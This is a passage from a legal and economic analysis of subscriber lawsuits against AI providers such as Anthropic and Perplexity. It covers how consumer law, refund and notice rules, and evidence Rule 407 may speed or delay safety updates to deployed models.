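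Constantin reported that Tse also rejected a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening usage limits during billing periods. This seems to be the closest any court has come to judging a change to an AI service that people had already paid for. Such a claim is difficult because Anthropic's terms let it change the service without notice. Like the PlayStation owners who sued Sony, the subscribers have done better by challenging Anthropic's advertising than by challenging its changes to the service.

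According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026), the plaintiffs had until 2 December to try to fix any of the dismissed claims. If they did not, Anthropic had to answer the remaining claims by 16 December. Nobody has yet proved that the advertising misled anyone.

Radar Digital reported that Anthropic had already changed its plans in November, replacing the $200 plan with one called Ultra at the same price. Ultra offers ten times Pro's weekly usage, with no five-hour limit for verified accounts. The $100 plan now offers five times Pro's usage both per session and per week. These promises are smaller than "20x" but clearer, so a subscriber could more easily prove that Anthropic had broken one.

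### Full price for a worse Claude Code

In *Pascual v. Anthropic*, which became public in August 2026, subscribers allege that Anthropic kept charging full fees while the quality of its service was lower than it should have been.

In its account of Claude Code in the spring of 2026, Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults it had introduced itself. This helps the subscribers' case because they don't have to rely on their own tests to show that quality fell. But Anthropic's admission that quality fell is not an admission that it breached a contract, and the three faults would raise different legal questions.

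Lowering the default amount of reasoning was a deliberate design choice. Subscribers could argue that the change was deceptive if Anthropic had advertised a particular level of reasoning or hidden a reduction that mattered to their decision to keep paying. Subscribers who had chosen a higher setting might have lost nothing.

The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning was an accident, which makes a claim of intentional fraud hard to sustain, but American deception law doesn't usually require intent. The date Anthropic understood the problem could matter more, because selling subscriptions while engineers are still investigating confusing complaints is easier to defend than selling them after the engineers have found the bug.

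The third fault was the instruction to keep answers short, which Anthropic linked to a 3% drop on one evaluation. If the whole service had become 3% worse, a subscriber paying $100 a month would have lost $3 a month, but a drop on one evaluation doesn't directly measure what a subscriber lost. A programmer might not notice the difference in most tasks and then lose a day fixing one bad edit.

These faults could also have reduced how much work subscribers got done within their usage limits. If Claude loses track of why it edited a file, it may repeat the work, which uses up more of the subscriber's allowance. The subscriber could then run out sooner even if Anthropic hadn't changed the limit. This is an inference about how the product works, and the plaintiffs would need Anthropic's usage records to prove it.

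A European subscriber could bring a simpler version of this case under the conformity rules and ask for part of her fee back without having to identify a misleading statement.

### Perplexity's prepaid subscribers

Perplexity sells an AI search service that lets paying customers choose among models, including some made by other companies. In a suit filed in June 2026, subscribers allege that the company reduced their research features during terms they had already paid for and rerouted requests to weaker models without telling them.

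The rerouting allegation is an ordinary deception claim. Perplexity could defend itself by showing that it disclosed the switches, that they were brief technical failures, or that its plans never promised a particular model for every request.

The allegation about research features is more like Orkin's fee increase, if the plan specified what subscribers would get. Suppose a customer paid $200 for a one-year plan that included 100 research reports a month, and after three months the company cut this to 20. She has already paid $150 for the remaining nine months, and can't avoid the loss by cancelling unless she gets a refund. If the company had promised only "access to research", she would have a much weaker claim.

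Evidence should be easier to find here than in most disputes over unannounced changes. When Perplexity uses another company's model, that company normally charges for the request, so both businesses should have records of which model answered. Subscribers can't see those records, but their lawyers could ask for them if a judge lets the case proceed.

As the subscribers describe it, this conduct saved Perplexity money and protected nobody, so the company could hardly defend it as a safety measure.

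### A lawsuit over slower progress

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. According to the Associated Press, their central allegation was that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development.

The subscribers are suing under antitrust law, which protects competition. They have to show that companies that should have been competing agreed not to, and that customers were harmed as a result. They don't have to show that anyone lied to them or made their current model worse. A company that decides by itself to delay a dangerous model doesn't break the rule against such agreements.

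Subscribers allege that they lost out because a better product arrived late or never arrived. Suppose that without an agreement, a model worth an extra $5 a month to each subscriber would have come out four months earlier. Each subscriber has lost $20, even though her fee stayed the same and her existing model worked perfectly. Antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so ten million such subscribers could claim $600 million.

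Authorities have treated slower technical progress as an antitrust injury before. In 1969 the US government accused carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit competition on cleaning diesel exhaust. The delayed technology in those cases would have protected the public, whereas the AI companies' leaders supported slowing down because faster progress might endanger the public.

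That difference may help the companies less than it seems to. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would be unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Safety benefits can defeat an unfairness claim if they are large enough, but they are a much weaker defense of an agreement not to compete.

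The companies' better defence is that there was no agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest a real agreement, and several executives can share an opinion without having made one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a limited antitrust waiver for safety talks, which suggests that he thought the companies still needed permission. Anthropic had also released Fable 5.1 less than three weeks before the lawsuit, which a company that had agreed to stop would be unlikely to do.

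Even if the subscribers could prove an agreement, they would have to estimate what the companies would have released without it. Nobody knows how good those models would have been, or whether a provider would have had to withdraw one after an accident.

Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported that a federal judge in California had already dismissed another antitrust claim by ChatGPT users. They alleged that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. The facts differ from those in the slowdown case, so the decision offers little guidance on it.

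### Whether anyone is suing over a safety update

| Suit | What the subscribers attack | Connection to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn | An advertised amount of use, and tighter limits during billing periods | None alleged |
| Pascual | A worse service at the same price | None in Anthropic's account of the faults |
| Perplexity | Fewer features and hidden rerouting during prepaid terms | None alleged |
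| Slowdown | An alleged agreement about future models | Safety was the reason for the public statements |

No plaintiff in these suits asks a court to undo a safety update. The slowdown case comes closest, but it concerns models that companies allegedly held back, not changes to a deployed model. The families suing over deaths say that chatbots were too permissive, which is the opposite of what an angry subscriber might complain about.

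The retirement of GPT-4o and the suspension of Fable 5 don't appear to have led to any judgment about a changed model either. The small sums may be part of the reason. A monthly subscriber lost roughly $10 over GPT-4o and less than $7 over Fable 5, too little for a lawyer to take on a case for one person.

### Getting into court

A class action could combine millions of such losses, but many subscribers have agreed not to join one. Since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), American courts have generally enforced contracts that require consumers to bring claims individually in arbitration, even where a state's law would have allowed a class action. An OpenAI subscriber with the same complaint as Kahn would probably have to arbitrate alone.

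Anthropic's terms send disputes to courts in San Francisco, and Kahn relied on that clause when he chose where to sue. Anthropic's customers can therefore get public rulings, which OpenAI's customers mostly can't. A provider that forces people into private arbitration will have fewer published cases against it, so the number of published cases could give a false impression of which company treats its subscribers worse.

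Arbitration clauses also have limits. According to Law360, the judge in the case against Microsoft refused to send the ChatGPT users to arbitration. They had bought ChatGPT from OpenAI, not Microsoft, and a company that is not party to a contract often struggles to enforce its arbitration clause. In the slowdown case, the court may have to treat the four defendants differently because their customers agreed to different terms.

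### Proving the same loss for everyone

A judge must also approve a class action, a step called certification. The plaintiffs must usually show that questions common to the class matter more than individual ones, and that the claims of the people leading the case are typical of the class.

Kahn has some advantages here. He wants to represent everyone in the United States who has bought a Max plan through Anthropic's website or desktop app since 9 April 2025. He says there are thousands of these buyers, and they all saw nearly the same numbers. Anthropic chose California law in its terms, which makes it easier to apply one state's law to buyers from all fifty states.

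But those buyers aren't all in the same position. People who bought Max before the weekly limits existed may have got what the advertisement promised for the first few months. Many others use Claude Code for their jobs, so they can't sue under the law that protects only personal purchases. A judge could handle these differences by dividing the buyers into separate groups, or by certifying a class only for the contract and misrepresentation claims.

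The class also has to agree on how to measure the loss. Under *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the calculation must match the wrong that the plaintiffs are trying to prove. If a $200 subscriber got six times Pro's usage, there are several plausible answers:

- At the advertised rate of $10 for each multiple of Pro, she received $60 worth of usage and lost $140 a month.
- At Pro's own price of $20, she received $120 worth and lost $80.
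- At the rate that $100 subscribers really paid, she received about $171 worth and lost $29.

For 10,000 people over a year, the first method gives $16.8 million and the last about $3.5 million. Anthropic could argue for an even lower figure, because someone who works in short bursts benefits from a session allowance that really is twenty times larger.

Pascual's class would face a harder version of this problem because the faults in Claude Code affected people differently, depending on their settings and whether they resumed old sessions. The plaintiffs could use the Bavarian court's reasoning that everyone had paid for the same opportunity to use a service, and ask for the difference between its advertised value and its real value. They would then need an expert to estimate the value of a few weeks of slightly worse coding help, which is much harder than comparing two numbers in Anthropic's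 emails.

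## Whether the rules speed or delay safety updates

Although none of these subscribers is trying to reverse a safety update, consumer law could still affect updates that nobody challenges in court. A provider's lawyers might advise it to delay an update, keep an old model running or say less about a new restriction. A simple model of the provider's costs shows when following that advice would save it money, and research on software patches and car recalls offers some empirical evidence.

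### Updating today or in 30 days

Suppose a provider with 200,000 monthly and 100,000 annual subscribers finds a flaw in its deployed model. It can add a rough safety classifier today or a more accurate one in 30 days. Either would fix the flaw, but the rough one would block more harmless requests and cause more subscribers to leave. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Cost to the provider | Rough classifier today | Better classifier in 30 days |
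|---|---|---|
| Monthly subscribers who leave | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Lost profit, at $60 each | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected cost of lawsuits over the update | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $800,000 | $350,000 |

Waiting saves the provider $450,000, or $15,000 a day. But until it updates the model, the flaw keeps hurting people, and the provider expects some of that harm to cost it money through compensation and a worse reputation. It will therefore update today if it expects these losses to exceed $15,000 a day.

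An urgent flaw in a deployed model might help criminals break into hospital computers, causing $2 million of expected harm a day. If the provider bears a quarter of that, waiting costs it $500,000 a day, so it updates the model immediately.

A gradual improvement might make the model slightly more careful about mixing medicines, preventing $20,000 of harm a day. The provider bears only a quarter of that harm, or $5,000 a day, so it waits, and other people bear most of the $600,000 of harm that follows. If the provider had to pay for all of the harm, waiting would cost it more than it saved. Product liability pushes providers toward paying for all of it.

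### Adding a notice rule and a refund

Now suppose the law requires 30 days' notice of every change, with a $5 million penalty for violations. The requirement doesn't delay the gradual improvement, because the provider was going to wait anyway. Waiting to fix the urgent flaw would cost the provider $15 million, so it updates today and pays the penalty. A provider that always obeyed the law would wait, and the flaw would do $60 million of harm.

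If providers weigh the penalty in this way, the rule does the most damage when a flaw is serious but not catastrophic. Suppose a flaw causes $200,000 of harm a day, of which the provider bears $50,000. Without the rule, the provider would update today. With the rule, waiting costs the provider $1.5 million but saves it $5.45 million, so it waits while the flaw does another $6 million of harm. The rule causes the same delay for every flaw that costs the provider between $15,000 and about $182,000 a day.

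Attackers can also learn from advance notice that a model has a flaw worth looking for while they can still exploit it. These numbers don't include that risk.

A pro-rata refund affects timing much less. Suppose there is no notice rule, but annual subscribers can leave and get back the unused part of their $240. They leave at the same rate as monthly subscribers and have an average of six months left, so the average refund is $120. Refunds cost the provider $600,000 if it updates today and $300,000 if it waits. It updates today if the flaw costs it more than $25,000 a day, so it still fixes the moderate flaw today.

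The refund matters more for small improvements, because it affects whether the provider makes them. Without refunds, the gradual improvement costs $350,000 and saves the provider $5,000 a day, so the provider recovers the cost in 70 days. With refunds, that takes 130 days, so a provider that plans to replace the model in four months might not make the improvement.

These thresholds would change with different numbers. But a refund rule costs little if few people dislike the update, while a notice rule delays even an update that nobody minds.

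The $5 million penalty also overstates the risk under current law. In the United States, same-day notice should usually satisfy Section 5, and in the EU, Article 19 allows some flexibility in emergencies.

### Old models, vague promises and silence

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days of withdrawing it because customers were angry, not because a court ordered it to. Consumer law could add to this pressure, since a European subscriber may be able to demand her old model back if the provider replaced it only to save money. Each extra model a provider keeps running needs its own safeguards, so its safety team might have to build and test the same fix several times. But the subscriber's claim would probably fail if the old model was dangerous, so this legal pressure should mostly affect models retired for commercial reasons.

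Legal risk could also make providers promise less. Amazon won in Bavaria partly because it had never promised films without advertising. For the same reason, an AI company might stop publishing how often its classifiers make mistakes, and customers and researchers would then know less about safety. The evidence so far is mixed. While defending against the "20x" lawsuit, Anthropic replaced that figure with a smaller but clearer one. Vague promises also put off buyers, and in the EU they don't exempt a provider from the normal standard of quality.

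The criticism of Fable 5's hidden safeguard might also discourage disclosure, because a cynical lawyer could conclude that Anthropic should have kept quiet about it. That would be risky advice. Employees talk, plaintiffs can obtain internal records, and a completely secret restriction would have given plaintiffs a much stronger deception claim. But a provider that is confident nobody will find out may still keep a restriction secret.

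### When a safety update becomes evidence

A provider might also fear that jurors will treat a safety update as an admission that the earlier model was unsafe. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits this risk in US federal courts. If a measure would have made an earlier injury less likely, a plaintiff can't use it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. For example, a man injured in May by following a chatbot's dosage advice couldn't use a July fix to prove that the model had been defective.

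The drafting committee's notes, reprinted with *Rule 407* (2010) in the US Code, give two reasons for not allowing a later fix as proof of fault. A fix doesn't show that anyone was at fault, since the world "gets wiser as it gets older". More importantly, the committee didn't want to discourage people from making things safer.

Plaintiffs can still use a later fix for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the defendant disputes it, proving that a precaution was feasible. *Navigating the Boundaries* (Schuchard, 2026) describes a Maryland case in which a patient died after doctors stopped his blood thinner before an operation. The hospital later changed its protocol, but the court excluded the new protocol because the doctor had called restarting the drug inadvisable, not impossible. Similarly, a provider could probably tell jurors that it held back a classifier because it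 blocked too many harmless questions, and its later fix would stay out of evidence. If the provider said that nobody could have built the classifier in time, the plaintiff could show that the provider built it a month later.

The rule doesn't fit AI updates well because it covers only measures taken after the injury. Providers often release an update to a small group first. Suppose 10% of users get a fix on Monday and everyone else gets it on Friday, but someone with the old version is hurt on Wednesday. Monday's release came before the injury, so the rule doesn't exclude evidence of it. This gives lawyers a reason to dislike gradual releases, even though they are a good way to catch a bad update.

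Rule 407 also doesn't exclude evidence of a fix that a company considered and rejected. In a patent case that Schuchard discusses, a company kept selling certain products after its lawyer suggested that it stop, and the judge held that the rule didn't exclude the suggestion. If managers at an AI company reject an engineer's proposal for a classifier, the rule wouldn't keep that proposal from jurors either, which gives managers a good reason to take it seriously. The rule applies only at trial, so plaintiffs may be able to obtain records that jurors never see.

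Subscribers' claims are less predictable than injury claims. *Subsequent Remedial Contractual Measures* (Sheppard, 2022) found that most federal appeals courts that have decided the question apply the rule to contract cases, but the Eighth Circuit and some trial courts don't. Judges also disagree about corrected advertising. According to Schuchard, a federal judge in New York refused to treat the removal of website claims as an admission that they were false. A federal judge in Illinois allowed evidence of revised brochures, reasoning that misleading advertising isn't a sudden event like an accident. So a provider that removes the claim "never blocks legitimate security research" when it adds a classifier can't be sure that jurors won't hear about the removal.

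State courts have their own versions of the rule. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), a passenger was badly hurt when a vehicle fell into a canyon, and the manufacturer later changed the gearbox from aluminium to iron. The Supreme Court of California held that the jury could hear about the change because the state's rule didn't apply to strict liability, under which the passenger had to prove a defect but not carelessness. The court thought it "manifestly unrealistic" that a mass producer would leave a product dangerous just to keep evidence from a jury. California's version matters for AI because Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a state court there.

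Rule 407 of the Texas Rules of Evidence generally bars using a later fix to prove that a product was defective, but it allows a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a buyer to be used as proof. If a chatbot counts as a product, the developer's lawyer would prefer an email about "improved medical safeguards" to one admitting that the model had recommended dangerous doses. The vaguer email would be worse for subscribers who had already followed the advice.

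*Ault* is probably right about urgent flaws, because $15 million in expected losses matters more to the provider than one piece of evidence. It is less convincing about small improvements. If the gradual improvement added $100,000 to the expected cost of each of three pending injury cases, it would take 130 days to pay for itself instead of 70, the same delay the refunds caused.

Jurors may also react in ways that help the defendant. Chao's *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures* describes two experiments with more than 1,700 mock jurors. In both, evidence of a later fix made jurors more likely to find the defendant liable. But in the snowboard experiment, it also reduced average damages from $310,000 to $259,000 and made jurors blame the injured man more. Together, these effects significantly reduced what he would have received. The staircase experiment showed no such reduction.

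All these rules grew out of cases in which the defendant repaired something after an accident. A provider that retrains its model every month may fix a problem before it learns that anyone was hurt. *Who Knew?*, by Boyko and Vacca, examines fixes made without knowledge of the injury. Excluding evidence of such a fix does less to encourage safety, since the provider wasn't thinking about that lawsuit, though it may have feared lawsuits in general.

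Peck (2022) observes that manufacturers retain control over connected products after selling them. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) makes a related criticism of American product liability law, which traditionally asks whether a product was defective when it was sold. The paper proposes dividing responsibility among developers, businesses that deploy a model and users, and clarifying each one's duty to respond to failures after release. Such a duty would increase the legal risk of delaying an update, whether or not jurors could hear about the update itself.

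### How consumer law could help

Honest advertising makes later safety updates easier. A provider that has advertised its security help as "subject to safety limits" can add a classifier immediately without breaking a promise. But a bolder claim brings the sales team new subscribers right away, while the safety team may face the consequences a year later, so the law helps only if managers consider both effects.

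Planned retirement has a similar benefit, because a provider that announced an end date at the start has less reason to keep the model running afterwards. But a fixed date could delay the withdrawal of a dangerous model unless the promise has an exception for emergencies.

Refunds give providers a reason to build more accurate classifiers. In the example, the better classifier saves $450,000 in lost profit and lawsuits, and refunds raise that to $750,000. But a provider could also block fewer harmless requests by making the classifier weaker. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless because this makes it harder to get a dangerous one through. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Refunds would pressure Anthropic to shrink that margin. Shrinking it might be sensible when the risk is minor, but not when the harm could include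 shutting down a hospital.

Consumer law can also punish companies that present cost cuts as safety updates. Suppose a provider can save $30,000 a day by switching to a cheaper model, and the law requires 30 days' notice except for safety updates. Falsely calling the switch a safety update would let the provider skip the notice period and save $900,000. To make lying unprofitable on average, the penalty would have to exceed $9 million if the chance of being caught is one in ten, or $1.8 million if it is one in two.

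Providers often have mixed motives for changing a model, which makes it hard to prove that they lied about their reasons. The dissenting judge in *Ault* noted that manufacturers often change products to cut costs or increase sales, and that carmakers make hundreds of changes each year. A smaller AI model might be both cheaper to run and less useful to a terrorist. A fair test would be whether the provider would have made the change even if it had saved no money.

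Records from before the change would help to show whether it was made for safety. A real safety update should leave reports of the danger, test results and an estimate of how many harmless requests the new safeguard would block. If the only records are forecasts of computing costs, the safety explanation looks false. In an emergency, a provider could document most of this afterwards, but it should at least have a dated report of the problem.

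### Software patches and car recalls

Research on software suggests that companies fix security flaws faster when the flaws are made public. In a 2010 study, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found that publicly disclosing a flaw made a software company almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Companies also patched severe flaws sooner than less severe ones. Google's security researchers use the threat of disclosure to get faster fixes. They normally give a company 90 days before publishing a flaw's details, but only seven if attackers are already exploiting it.

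This applies quite well to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Publishing details of a jailbreak after an update should be less dangerous than publishing details of an ordinary software flaw after a patch, because a change to a hosted model can reach everyone at once, while ordinary software stays vulnerable until customers install the patch. But a new classifier rarely blocks a jailbreak completely, and Fable 5's didn't, so a very detailed explanation could still help someone find what it misses.

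Research on liability for software flaws applies less well to chatbots. In 2011 August and Tunca modelled what would happen if software companies had to pay for their customers' losses from attacks, and found that this did not make society better off in the short run. In their model, customers decide whether to install patches. Chatbot subscribers don't make that decision, so the result may not apply to them.

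Rushed updates can also cause harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A rushed safety classifier could similarly block emergency medical questions for every user of a chatbot. Gradual releases limit this risk, so it is unfortunate that Rule 407 protects them less well.

A hidden fix can make a safety problem harder to investigate, as happened with a General Motors ignition switch that could slip out of position, turning off the engine and disabling the airbags. In 2006 an engineer approved a better switch without changing the part number, which made it much harder for the company's own investigators to understand why older cars were crashing and newer ones weren't. GM didn't begin its recall until 2014, and its compensation fund eventually linked the switch to 124 deaths. An AI provider that fixes a model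 without disclosing the change or renaming the model could confuse its own investigators in the same way.

Car recalls also seem to reduce accidents. Bae and Benítez-Silva estimated in 2011 that a 10% increase in a car model's recall rate reduced its accidents by 0.8% to 1.6%. Recalls for more hazardous defects had a larger effect. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for AI updates, and a chatbot's failures are harder to count than car accidents.

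American recall law doesn't make carmakers delay a fix until they have notified every owner, which makes it a useful precedent for AI updates. A manufacturer must report a safety defect to the government within five working days of identifying it and offer a free remedy. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings to its driver-assistance system. It began sending the software update that month and planned to mail letters to owners in February.

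### Five legal designs

An emergency exception would let a provider make an urgent change first and give notice afterwards, much as Tesla did. Google's European terms already include one. In the example, an exception limited to catastrophes would save the provider a penalty on the urgent flaw but wouldn't change when the provider acted. The exception would prevent the $6 million of harm from the moderate flaw only if it also covered moderate flaws.

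Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much new ability they give an attacker, how many tasks they work for, how easy they are to use and how easily people can find them. A regulator could use similar criteria to define an emergency. But Anthropic promises immediate action only for the most severe class, and a definition limited to that class would be too narrow.

Article 19 already gives EU consumers a right to cancel with a refund. This right barely delays urgent or moderate updates, but it may discourage gradual ones.

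A safe harbour would protect a provider from lawsuits over safety changes it had properly documented. The nearest proposal is Sayyed's request that the FTC declare safety training and disclosed refusals lawful. In the example, removing the cost of lawsuits lowers the threshold for updating today from $15,000 a day to $10,000, which doesn't change the decision for any of the three flaws. A safe harbour would help more if providers greatly feared such lawsuits, but subscribers don't seem to be bringing them.

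*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes a US Food and Drug Administration scheme that lets manufacturers of AI medical devices specify in advance what kinds of changes they expect to make and how they will control them. A similar scheme for chatbots could make a safe harbour harder to abuse. If a provider had to register its plan for adding classifiers, it couldn't make a change to cut costs and invent the whole safety explanation afterwards. However, the plan might not cover the changes needed to stop a completely new kind of attack.

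Users like having temporary access to the old version, and Article 19 encourages it. Facchini wants providers to keep fixed versions stable so that businesses know which model their tests describe. Keeping old versions available suits a gradual improvement, since a few cautious users can take longer to move. It would undermine an urgent fix, because criminals exploiting the flaw to attack hospitals would choose the old version. Ferrario and Hatherley mention the alternative of designing updates so that a system's behaviour stays the same where users most depend on it.

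Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for deciding when a provider must disclose or retest a change. A change in what the model can do, a measurable shift in its behaviour or a new component could each trigger the duty. Ferrario and Hatherley also prefer a threshold, because users would ignore a log of every tiny adjustment. Facchini wants each answer to identify the version that produced it. A public log built on these ideas would cost little and wouldn't delay updates if providers could record each change on the day they made it.

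A log is useful only if people can check it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine AI companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside testing, so they propose a safe harbour for researchers who test models in the public interest. The safe harbour would increase the chance of catching a cost cut disguised as a safety update. A log could also help injured people identify the version that harmed them, which would make the provider bear more of the harm. A provider that had to bear all of the harm would make even the gradual improvement today.

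| Design | Urgent flaw | Moderate flaw | Gradual improvement | Gain from a false safety label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days' notice of every change | Today, with a $5 million penalty | In 30 days | In 30 days | None |
| The same, with an emergency exception | Today | Today, if it counts as an emergency | In 30 days | $900,000 |
| Refunds, with notice on the day | Today | Today | In 30 days, if at all | None |
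| Safe harbour from lawsuits | Today | Today | In 30 days | Up to $200,000 |
| Old version available for 30 days | Today, but attackers can keep the old version | Today, with some harm continuing | In 30 days | The cost of running the old model, if safety updates are exempt |
| Public change log | Today | Today | In 30 days, or today if liability rises enough | None, with a higher risk of exposure |

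A rule requiring refunds and same-day notice, recorded in a public log, does best on these numbers. The provider doesn't need an emergency exception because it never has to wait, and it gains nothing by falsely calling a change a safety update because it owes the same refund whatever its reason. The main losers are customers who need time more than money, such as a developer who takes five months to test a replacement model. A longer notice period for planned retirements would help them without delaying urgent fixes.
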